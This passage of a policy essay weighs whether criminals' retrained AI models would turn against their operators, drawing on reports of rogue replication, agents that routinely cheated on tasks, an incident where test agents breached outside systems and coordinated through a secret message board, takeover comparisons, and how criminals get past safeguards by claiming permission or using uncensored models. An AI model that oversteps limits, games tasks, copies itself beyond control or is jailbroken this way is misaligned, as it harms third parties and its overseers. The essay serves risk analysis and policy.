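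Some outcomes also fall between a faulty chatbot and a takeover. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons why a misaligned AI might act before it is strong enough to win. It might have a limited goal, overestimate its chances, or accept poor odds because it expects its developers to delete it. The piece cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who suggests that a model facing replacement within months may have to go rogue as soon as it has any chance of success.

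If a small actor frequently retrains and discards its models, a model with long-term aims would have a reason to act early, while people could still stop it. The damage would be smaller than if it had waited, and other developers might learn from the failure. But this applies only to a model that has stable aims and understands its situation, and there is little evidence that harmful fine-tuning produces such a model.

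### Copies outside the operator's control

A criminal normally limits the harm his model does. He wants money and wants to avoid prison, so he will often stop once he has been paid or thinks the police are getting close. An agent that copies itself to computers he doesn't control can continue after he wants it to stop. This is the main reason a disloyal agent might do more harm than a loyal one, even if its own aims are no crueller than his.

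METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has studied this threat under the name "rogue replication". According to a summary in PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR concluded that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down stealthy groups of rogue agents. Even so, METR decided to concentrate on general autonomy and adaptability, which an agent would also need for many other dangerous activities, rather than prioritise a specific test threshold for rogue replication.

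Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have since each given METR access to their most capable internal model and answered a detailed questionnaire. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, instances of a model that run without the company's permission.

The likely motive is mundane. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that companies train their models to be very aggressive about solving a problem, or at least convincing people they have solved it. More computing power helps them do this. METR reported that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, often flagrantly. A gang that rewards a hacking agent for reported successes would encourage the same tendency with less supervision.

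These findings weaken the idea that an AI needs hatred of humans or a grand ambition to escape its operator's control. They don't show that a small actor could produce an agent able to survive on its own, because they concern the strongest models of four very rich companies. Starting a small unauthorised deployment is also much easier than keeping it running for months against people trying to remove it.

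### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

An incident at OpenAI, which is not a malicious developer, provides some evidence about who is harmed when agents exceed their limits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, during internal tests of hacking skills with reduced safeguards, the company's models compromised part of its own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A highly capable, unreleased model was mainly responsible. The agents also accessed other outside systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

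OpenAI was slow to realise what had happened. It told the public on 21 July, in a statement it later updated as the investigation continued (OpenAI, 2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios writes that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials after an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, having responded to the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it.

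The agents do not seem to have wanted to hurt Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said they acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious. Their behavior was more purposeful than emergent misalignment usually is. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, which focuses on how the agents worked together through a secret message board. At OpenAI's request, the analysis covered only 7 to 13 July, so it provides little independent evidence about the earlier months.

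The incident is evidence of how much harm a disloyal agent can do, but it doesn't directly test the fourth premise. Any breach in OpenAI's tests made matters worse, because a loyal agent there would have harmed nobody. But a gang would use a loyal agent to rob people, so disloyalty is worse for the public only if the agent does more damage than the gang had planned.

A disloyal agent could easily do more harm than a loyal one if it goes too far in pursuing its task. An agent that carries out a theft and also breaks into ten other companies increases the harm, unlike one that sabotages the theft. In the Hugging Face breach, the agent overreached in this way. In the formula, the harm from a disloyal agent would then be the harm from a loyal one plus something extra, so the premise would be false even if the agent never rebelled.

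A gang would probably respond worse than OpenAI did. OpenAI investigated, contacted the victim, hired outside advisers and published its findings. A gang would have little reason to warn anyone and might keep whatever the agent stole. But a gang's agent would probably reach fewer systems, because OpenAI was running a highly capable unreleased model on hardware that no gang could afford. The victims might still take longer to learn who had attacked them.

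### Whether the human or the AI would be worse

So far, a capable model has seemed less dangerous if it is loyal. This could be wrong if the person it obeys is bad enough. Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) compares a person who uses AI to seize control of the world with an AI that seizes control for itself. Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad, though he presents this as a rough note and has limited confidence in its conclusions.

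Davidson expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than the average human, because companies reward their models for being kind and honest and can monitor a model much more closely than a society can monitor a person. Evolution, he argues, often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life sometimes still does.

But the comparison should be between the people and AI systems that would take over, not the average ones. A person willing to seize the world is more likely to be ruthless, vengeful or sadistic. An AI that seized it would have done so despite its developers' attempts to make it accept human control, which suggests that their attempts to give it good values may have failed too. Davidson thinks this inference about AI is only moderately strong, because an AI might have learned decent values without learning to leave power in human hands.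 He also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human would, unless the human followed an AI's advice.

He himself gives several reasons for doubt. Much of the training for future models may consist of automated tasks that reward productivity, with a smaller share that teaches kindness. A human who has secured absolute power may also have less reason to mistreat people than while seeking it.

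Readers on the forum LessWrong raised further objections to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. The commenter evhub thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy but not if it is hard, and expected training that rewards only outcomes to make alignment much harder. Another commenter pointed out that AI systems often learn goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended. He argued that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, whereas many unintended goals would lead to extinction as a side effect.

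Someone replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this. A dictator who could replace everyone with AI companions might do so, and past conquerors may have spared people mainly because they needed them. The other commenter answered that even a terrible dictatorship could later improve, while extinction is permanent. Participants also disagreed about what Davidson's arguments supported, and one came away thinking, with significant uncertainty, that human takeover would probably be better.

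Davidson's argument supports the fourth premise less than its title suggests. He expects AI to have decent values because companies train their models to be kind. A malicious developer may have removed that training or trained for the opposite, so his reason for optimism is weakest for malicious developers' models.

Disloyalty protects the public when a model disobeys because some of its original training survived. Suppose a terrorist retrains a model to help with a weapon, but it refuses or gives him useless instructions because it retains its earlier training against mass murder. The public is much better off because the model is disloyal to him. The insecure-code models have some of this resistance, since they mostly still refused openly harmful requests. But a model that helps nobody because it has become generally malicious would not protect the public once it could act on its own.

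The stakes are also usually smaller. Davidson is concerned with people who might take over the world, and most criminals have no realistic prospect of that. If the operator only wants to steal money, a loyal model does limited harm, while an uncontrolled one might do more. The difference is smaller for the few groups that want mass death, since a model loyal to them could be about as dangerous as one that escaped their control.

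### Defence by better-controlled models

The damage an uncontrolled model does also depends on the defenses and competition it faces. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues that the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, keep their models aligned or under control, even if others build misaligned models without safeguards. Well-controlled models can help defend against attacks and can compete with misaligned models for resources and in research.

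A small actor who retrains last year's open-weight model will usually face defenders with better models and far more computing power, which is a good reason not to assign an enormous harm to every disloyal model. If defences prevented 80% of the harm from loyal and disloyal agents alike, the expected harm in the capable case after repair would fall from 145 to 29, but a disloyal agent would still be ten times as harmful as a loyal one.

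Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is much less optimistic, arguing that powerful and well-meaning AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. He thinks the only workable solutions may be extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI.

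In his introduction to brain-like AGI, Byrnes adds that for a time there may be no AGI under control, and so no good ones to help. He says an out-of-control AGI could also lie, steal and cause blackouts, and would not have to settle disagreements among people with different goals. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* similarly argues that attackers can ignore laws that defenders have to obey, but it regards the balance between attack and defence as uncertain.

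Shlegeris's argument seems stronger for the models that small actors can retrain today, while Byrnes's objections apply mainly to systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe before anyone could respond. But Shlegeris's defence works only if the stronger developers control their models. The Hugging Face incident counts somewhat against relying on the leading laboratories for this, because the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, which were among the most capable in the world.

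Some defences also work better against a loyal model than a disloyal one. If police arrest a gang and seize its computers, they will probably stop a model that depends on the gang. A disloyal model with copies elsewhere would keep running, and the threat of prison would not deter it. The gang might want to stop the model too, particularly if it was wasting their money or drawing attention to them. But to get help from the police or the company that owned the affected computers, the gang would have to admit what it had built.

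## How criminals, terrorists and omnicidal groups would respond to the risk

The fifth premise of the self-defeat argument is that so many dangerous actors end up with disloyal models they can't repair that the overall risk changes. This looks false at present, mainly because most criminals who use AI seem to use models they haven't trained for harm. The argument might still partly hold if fear of losing control stopped people from training harmful models. But that depends on what they want, and some of the people governments most want to deter have little reason to be afraid.

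### What criminals use

*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompt logs that Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected from malicious hackers' computers. The logs came from products such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Most of the hackers got past the safeguards, usually with little more than a claim that they had permission. One switched from a model that restricted him to an uncensored one, which did the task.

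Posts on criminal forums have a similar emphasis. According to CNews' *Теневой ИИ* (2026), the Russian security company Bi.Zone examined more than 7,400 of them and found that 77% concerned ways round the restrictions on public models. Another 22% concerned uncensored models, some free and others costing up to $990 a month. About 30% of the uncensored models were public models with jailbreaking prompts already added, and the rest were open-source models modified to produce malicious content without restriction.

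Google reports that the underground market for AI tools matured in 2025, but sellers often exaggerate what they have built. One service, Xanthorox, is advertised as an independent model, but Google found that it relies on jailbroken commercial models, including Google's own Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Researchers from the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University studied the leaked code of another "hacker AI" and found an ordinary open model from Mistral with an instruction to act as if it had no restrictions, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*.

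The more advanced attackers also seem to build on other people's models. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, says that attackers increasingly deploy systems of several agents instead of prompting a chatbot. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes one such system, which Google's analysts found on an exposed server. The system compared web applications before and after a security update, looked for the flaw the update had fixed, wrote an attack and launched it with no human involved. It was connected to several frontier models and some local ones.

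Attackers who can cheaply buy access to a capable model have little reason to train one. Some break into companies' cloud accounts and run AI at the victims' expense, which has cost more than $100,000 in a single day. Others resell stolen access for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, as IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports. Models with disabled safeguards are also on sale.

This evidence probably understates private training. Talos could collect only the logs that commercial tools leave behind, and forum posts show what people talk about, which may differ from what they do. A gang that trains a model on its own hardware and tells nobody is very hard to count. Habits may also be changing. In June, Antipov (2026) reported in *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini* that hackers were boycotting the three main commercial chatbots in large numbers. But hackers who leave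 ChatGPT can download an uncensored model instead of training their own.

Some criminals want to train their own models. Bi.Zone found developers looking for specialists to fine-tune their models on malware source code and detailed accounts of how attackers exploit vulnerabilities. Such models would be close to the malware assistant discussed earlier, whose training rewards it for giving users what they ask for. In experiments, training of that kind, including jailbreak-tuning, left models mostly obedient. Developers can also train a model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. *AI in the Crosshairs* (Maier, 2026) reports that Anthropic's September 2026 threat report lists illicit distillation among seven kinds of misuse. Copying a well-behaved model's answers seems unlikely to make the copy disloyal, unless the developer selects for harmful answers.

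The self-defeat argument therefore covers only a small part of what criminals do with AI. It is stronger if it claims only that criminals' models will fail them. Bi.Zone tested the most popular uncensored models and found that none could produce a ready-to-use tool. The best scripts were sensibly designed, but key parts didn't work properly, and the worst didn't run at all. These are failures of competence, though, and they will become rarer as open models improve. Positive Technologies estimates that open models match closed ones on hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months. The user's skill also matters a great deal. Biasini found that novices got limited tools out of AI, while experienced hackers built very sophisticated ones.

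### Criminals who want money

A criminal who wants money needs his tools to work, so he has reason to test them. The owner of the exposed server had labelled his model access as being for a "pilot", which suggests that he was trying the system out before relying on it. But others are less careful. After the release of updates for two flaws in the programming language PHP in October 2026, people posted hundreds of supposed attacks on the flaws that didn't work, and either hadn't checked them or didn't care.

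Carelessness sets these people back less than one might expect. If a criminal charges his computing to somebody else's cloud account, he can fail many times before he gets something useful. He can also change tools, as the hacker in the Talos logs did. A disloyal model would then protect the public only by delaying him briefly.

Criminals do sometimes pay for AI that disappoints them. The service with the Mistral model advertised self-modifying malware and automatic network scanning, but it mostly paraphrased public articles about security. About 200 of its more than 4,000 registered users had paid. The seller cheated these customers, but the model followed its operator's instructions.

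Fear of a rogue AI probably matters little to these groups, because the models they can get today are unlikely to threaten them personally. They are more familiar with the risk of prison, and they already accept some of that risk to work faster. Google says the agent systems attackers now use leave traffic and code that make the attackers easier to catch.

### Terrorists with limited aims

Most terrorists have goals they can achieve only if the world survives. Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by wrecking global society, and that the Islamic State could not build a Muslim-controlled Middle East with weapons that destroy everything. For the same reason, such groups have a motive to avoid a powerful AI they can't direct. It might kill their own supporters or take the territory they want.

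The strength of this motive depends on how serious the danger is. A terrorist cell that retrains an open model today would normally risk a botched attack or a leaked plan, and it already accepts those risks when it uses explosives or takes on new recruits. It would have much more to fear from an AI that could cause a catastrophe by itself. A group with limited aims would then have good reason to hold back, if its leaders understood that they couldn't control the AI. They could also choose a weaker model that they could control, which might be enough for the attack they planned.

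### People who want everyone dead

Omnicidal actors are people who want to kill everyone. Torres's examples include apocalyptic believers who think the world must be destroyed to be saved, and ecoterrorists who see human extinction as necessary to save the biosphere. Others are negative utilitarians, who think the ultimate aim of morality is to minimise suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart noted in 1958 that this aim seems to call for destroying humanity, since nobody would be left to suffer.

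If a member of an omnicidal group loses control of a highly capable AI, he may get what he wanted. Warning him that his model might escape and wipe out humanity would not deter him and might encourage him. The self-defeat argument works only if the operator believes he has something to lose, and he may not.

Someone who wants to kill everyone still needs competent, obedient help from today's retrained models, because they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe without him. A model that sabotaged his work or gave him nonsense would thwart him as much as it would anyone else. The argument that losing control of a model would thwart a malicious developer therefore holds for him only until models can cause a catastrophe on their own.

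A malicious developer's exact aim also matters. Torres's chapter *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes four: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting a global war, and causing extinction. Someone like Ted Kaczynski, who in Torres's account wanted civilisation to collapse but not humanity to die out, should dislike the idea of an uncontrolled AI, because it might keep factories and power stations running for its own purposes. Even a negative utilitarian might hesitate, because an AI takeover might leave survivors, and Torres expects such people to prefer weapons that kill everyone to weapons that leave survivors in pain. Both arguments apply to people who act consistently with their aims, and people who plan mass murder may not reason so carefully.

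### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a group that wanted to cause mass death and repeatedly failed. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) used accounts from key members to study its weapons programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo*. Bleek summarises the biological weapons programme in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology. The cult produced enormous quantities of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin. The liquid had no toxic effect on mice, but the cult sprayed it from trucks near airports, naval bases and government buildings. Nobody seems to have fallen ill. The cult later tried anthrax, using a harmless vaccine strain that it apparently hoped to make lethal,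 but this also failed.

The programme put Aum's own members in danger. Several seem to have inhaled the anthrax material by accident, and one reportedly fell into a fermenting tank and nearly drowned. The material was harmless, but Bleek thinks that if Aum had made a potent agent, members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it. Aum took this risk even though it cared about its own survival, as shown by its doctrine that only its members would survive the coming apocalypse.

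Fear of the police did change Aum's behaviour. The group avoided getting bacteria from legitimate collections, presumably because investigators could have traced them. When police arrested three of its leaders over a land purchase in 1990, it expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, but it started again in 1992.

Repeated failure led Aum to switch to chemical weapons rather than give up, and in March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500 (Zanders, 1999, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). A group whose retrained model acted against it could similarly switch to a jailbroken commercial model or to a method that didn't involve AI.

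In *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (CNAS, 2011), Danzig explained why Aum did better with chemicals than with biology. Growing bacteria takes hands-on skill learned in a laboratory, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Retraining a model is probably more like the chemistry. Researchers publish their code, a developer can see within hours whether a run has worked, and a failed attempt costs little. If so, judging small actors by Aum's record in biology would probably underestimate their competence with AI.

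Aum is a single, very strange case, as Bleek stresses. Its members also faced a danger that everybody understands, while the idea that a model might act against its owner is new and rather abstract, so I expect the AI risk to be a weaker deterrent than anthrax.

### ChaosGPT and reckless experimenters

Some people may take the risk for fun or attention. In April 2023, an anonymous user modified the agent program Auto-GPT and told it to destroy humanity. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the agent, ChaosGPT, ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's ordinary paid service and could browse the web, save files and run code. Its user described it as a power-hungry, manipulative AI, and its other goals included world domination and immortality.

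ChaosGPT achieved little. It searched for the most destructive weapon ever built, found the Soviet Tsar Bomba, and then decided to seek influence on Twitter. Futurism reports that it also tried to recruit another GPT-3.5 agent, which replied that it stood for peace. ChaosGPT told that agent to ignore its programming, but this failed.

ChaosGPT is poor evidence for the self-defeat argument, because nobody had trained it for harm, and it did try to do what its user wanted but was too weak to succeed. The user's behaviour is more informative. Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT* reports that when he chose "continuous mode", the program displayed a warning that it might run forever or do things he would not normally authorise. He went ahead despite this explicit warning about losing control. He may well have known that GPT-3.5 couldn't hurt anyone, so this doesn't prove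 that he would do the same with a dangerous model. But with enough people experimenting, somebody will probably misjudge what a model can do.

### Whether fear of losing control deters anyone

The risk will deter malicious developers only if they know about it, believe it and care about it. The first condition is the easiest to meet, now that emergent misalignment has been widely publicized. But developers who follow the research will also learn that they can test for the problem for about ten dollars and often train it away, so those who know the most about the risk have the least reason to worry about it.

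Malicious people are harder to convince of the risk, because they have reason to distrust warnings from their enemies. After Aum's biological attacks failed, its leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time. A terrorist who reads an official warning that he will lose control of his model might suspect a similar trick.

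Even a malicious developer who believes the warning about losing control and cares about it may simply use a jailbroken model instead of training his own, which would leave his victims no safer.

Successful deterrence would be hard to detect, because someone who abandons a project for fear of losing control of the AI leaves no server or prompt log for analysts to find. Research on misuse doesn't always consider this kind of deterrence. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, for example, sets aside scenarios in which an AI clearly acts against its operators' decisions.

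Events in 2026 provide some indirect evidence of how attackers view the risk. In July, the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed publicly that even a leading laboratory could lose track of what its agents were doing. Attackers still used agents in the following months. The FBI warned in November that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source program for agent-run security testing, against banks, hospitals and governments since at least August. Somebody also used a modified version of PentAGI, a similar program, to scan many organisations in Asia between late August and early October. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, as saying that one can assume all such groups now use AI in some capacity. Other attackers may have held back, and these agents weren't necessarily running on models trained for harm.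 But the attackers who let a system find flaws and launch attacks with nobody watching don't seem very worried about control.

### Fifty attempts

Suppose deterrence fails and 50 groups each try to train a harmful model that works and stays loyal. Suppose also that each project has a 90% chance of failing, which is generous to the self-defeat argument. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.5%. On average, five would succeed.

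How much officials can rely on malicious developers losing control of their models depends on the kind of harm. If the groups are running separate frauds of similar size, a 90% failure rate prevents about 90% of the losses. If a single success could cause a catastrophe, the failure rate would have to be far higher to offer much protection. With about 50 independent projects, each with a 99% chance of failing, the chance of at least one success is still about 39%. Getting it below 5% would require each project to fail about 99.9% of the time.

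Failures may not be independent, though, because many groups start from the same few models. *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, describes a study of publicly accessible servers running open models. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys found that a significant portion used variants of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and a few others, and they found hundreds of cases where somebody had explicitly removed the safeguards. If a popular base model always turned disloyal after a certain kind of training, every group that trained it that way would fail.

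On the other hand, model files are easy to copy, so a group that trained a working model could sell it or give it away. In every row of the table, each project has a 90% chance of failure overall, but the rows differ in how much of that comes from a flaw shared by all 50 projects. The last column assumes that any working model reaches every group. Without copying, an average of five groups would have a working model in every row.

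| Chance that a shared flaw defeats all 50 projects | Each project's chance of success if it doesn't | Chance that at least one succeeds | Average number of groups with a working model, with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 99.5% | 49.7 |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 25 |
| 80% | 50% | 20% | 10 |
| 90% | 100% | 10% | 5 |

Shared flaws can thus greatly affect the chance that all the projects fail. But copying cancels the benefit of individual failures in every row except the last, where the projects all succeed or fail together.

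Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment varied between base models and even between runs of the same model, which suggests that retraining failures are only partly shared across attempts. A group whose model goes wrong can therefore switch to another base model, or sometimes just try again with the same one. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, a group would have about a 90% chance of succeeding within 22 attempts.

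Criminals who buy models from strangers have to worry about hidden triggers, and many products already on the market don't do what their sellers claim. A group with a good model may also prefer to keep it to itself. These obstacles would slow the spread of a working model, but probably wouldn't prevent it for long if buyers could test the model easily.

The chance of at least one success also depends on the number of projects, and falls to 41% if there are five groups instead of 50. But there might be so few only because the other groups are using models that already obey them, and difficulties in training would not stop those groups.

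Having many developers also makes accidents more likely. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a 1% chance per decade of accidentally setting off a weapon that would destroy civilisation. The chance that at least one does so within a decade is 99%. If each of the 50 projects had a 1% chance of producing a capable agent that escaped and did serious damage, the chance of at least one escape would be about 39%. A world with many malicious developers could easily get both a model that does what a criminal wants and another that its developer can't control and that does something worse.

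## What policy toward small actors can rest on

A government that accepted the self-defeat argument would worry less about small actors and might relax rules that burden honest developers. To see how far it should relax them, suppose officials are deciding whether to let a company publish a new open-weight model. Call the benefit of release B, and the harm that small actors would do if their models always worked as intended H. If self-defeat prevents a fraction s of that harm, release is worthwhile when

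B > (1 − s) × H

Officials who ignored self-defeat would require B to be greater than H. The two rules disagree only when B is between (1 − s) × H and H. If s is 10%, the benefit must be between 90% and 100% of the harm for them to disagree, and nobody can estimate either quantity that precisely. Self-defeat would have to prevent a large share of the harm to change many decisions, and it probably doesn't, because most criminals who use AI seem to use models they haven't trained for harm. If disloyal models do more damage than loyal ones, s is negative and officials should be stricter.

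### Four decisions and the cost of getting them wrong

A mistake about releasing open weights is the hardest to correct. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published that August, in the same way. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month. If officials allow a release because they expect criminals' retrained versions to fail, but those versions work, the copies stay in circulation.

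If officials hold back a model that few people would have misused, researchers, small firms and security teams lose a useful tool, but the developer can still publish it later. This favours waiting when the evidence is weak. However, these users lose more the longer the model is held back, and waiting may achieve nothing if a competitor publishes a similar model.

Screening compute customers means having cloud companies check who rents large amounts of computing power. This might catch a group that spends millions of dollars, but hardly anyone who retrains a downloaded model. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 6 × 10^17 arithmetic operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. A single leading AI chip can do that in about half an hour. If officials dropped screening because they expected small actors to fail, they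 would mainly lose a chance to catch the best-funded groups, which are also best able to test and repair their models. If they kept screening and small actors did fail, honest customers would do some paperwork and lose some privacy for little gain.

The case for imposing duties on people who modify models depends little on whether malicious developers lose control of the models they train, because criminals will ignore the duties anyway. The duties are mainly useful for reaching honest modifiers, who can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards even when they train it on harmless data. Officials would lose that protection if they exempted all modifiers on the grounds that malicious ones defeat themselves. But heavy duties on everyone would burden many hobbyists and small firms and still not constrain criminal gangs.

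Overspending on defence is probably the least harmful mistake. Faster security updates and better checks on DNA orders also protect people from attackers who don't use AI, and from agents that nobody controls. If the self-defeat argument is correct, some of the money will achieve less than planned. But if a government cuts the budget and the argument turns out to be wrong, hospitals and banks will face working attack tools with weaker protection, and may need years to rebuild what they lost.

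### How current law reaches small actors

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Even if the weights are open, the provider of a model that poses a systemic risk must evaluate it, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

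The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a rough test for this, which is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure, the Commission substitutes a fixed one, and the lowest it uses is 10^23 operations. A third of that is more than 50,000 times the computing power used in the retraining run described above, so a gang could turn a model into a fraud assistant without coming near the threshold.

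A rich group might reach the one-third threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used 4.9 × 10^24 operations to train gpt-oss-120b. A third of that would cost roughly $2.3 million, assuming $2 an hour for a chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The test measures how much computing someone used to train a model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is, because removing a model's refusals takes very little computing.

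American state laws exclude small actors more explicitly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also targets large developers. These thresholds make sense for laws that require safety plans and incident reports, because criminals wouldn't file them. The laws can still affect small actors indirectly by changing what large developers publish.

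A criminal who retrains a model mostly faces ordinary laws against fraud, hacking and terrorism. A disloyal model makes these laws harder to apply, since many offences require proof of intent. If a gang's AI agent broke into companies that nobody had told it to attack, the gang could say it never intended the attacks. A court might still find its members reckless, but prosecutors would have a harder case than if the agent had followed instructions. Tse and colleagues also regard it as unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to cause harm.

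They see the websites that host models as one of the main remaining places to apply controls after release. A host can check who uploads a model and remove one built for crime. But the original restrictions on use often disappear when users upload modified versions, and a gang that keeps its model on its own computers doesn't need a host.

### What risk assessors assume

Companies that assess open models don't generally expect malicious developers to fail. The most detailed public example is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Developers of open models had usually reported how often the published version refused harmful requests. That rate is a poor measure of what somebody could do after retraining the model, so Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss-120b for harm themselves before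 its release.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" describes an adversary who understands machine learning, has good tools for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Most criminal groups have far fewer resources, though Aum Shinrikyo was willing to spend millions on its weapons.

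The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model did as well as before on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

They compared the models with o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. It did much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. The hacking version barely improved on the original. It scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed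 any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisers reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach "High" capability, and OpenAI published the model. In biology, "High" means that a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The reassurance came from the model's limited abilities. Training it for harm improved its scores on the biology tests, partly because it stopped refusing, as a malicious developer would want. The tests measured capability and refusals, so they can't rule out that the model had also become disloyal. But OpenAI didn't treat its imagined adversary as less dangerous because of that possibility. This seems right to me for a worst-case test, because an adversary with a million-dollar budget can afford to check for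 misalignment and try to train it away.

METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judged that OpenAI had implemented five of those. The sixth was to set clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI told METR it had internal thresholds for biology but didn't share them, so outsiders can't check how close the model came to them.

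METR's review didn't cover adversaries with more resources than the study assumed, because they fell outside its threat model. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result. Small actors could then download a far more capable model than they could have made, and the start-up would already have dealt with any difficulty in training it.

There seems to be no public study from 2026 of retraining a stronger open model for harm at similar expense. The conclusion about gpt-oss-120b doesn't automatically apply to newer models. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores about 152 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, compared with about 141 for gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues themselves expected that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued.

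Tse and colleagues apply a similar worst-case standard in a framework written by Concordia AI, a social enterprise, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They recommend judging an open model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it. They distinguish four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. A stronger group can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for everyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but this is less reassuring if they can download a version from someone who has already removed them.

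Tse and colleagues leave loss of control over AI out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They say they would add the risk if the evidence changed. For now, the possibility that a model is disloyal neither raises nor lowers its assessed risk. That is a reasonable default for today's retrained models, but it would be less reasonable for capable agents, since a small actor may have no way to contain one that escapes.

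### How long defenders have to prepare

Dangerous abilities usually appear first in closed models, whose developers can monitor customers and cut them off. Defenders then have some time to prepare before an open model has the same abilities. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months, according to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its research on the subject.

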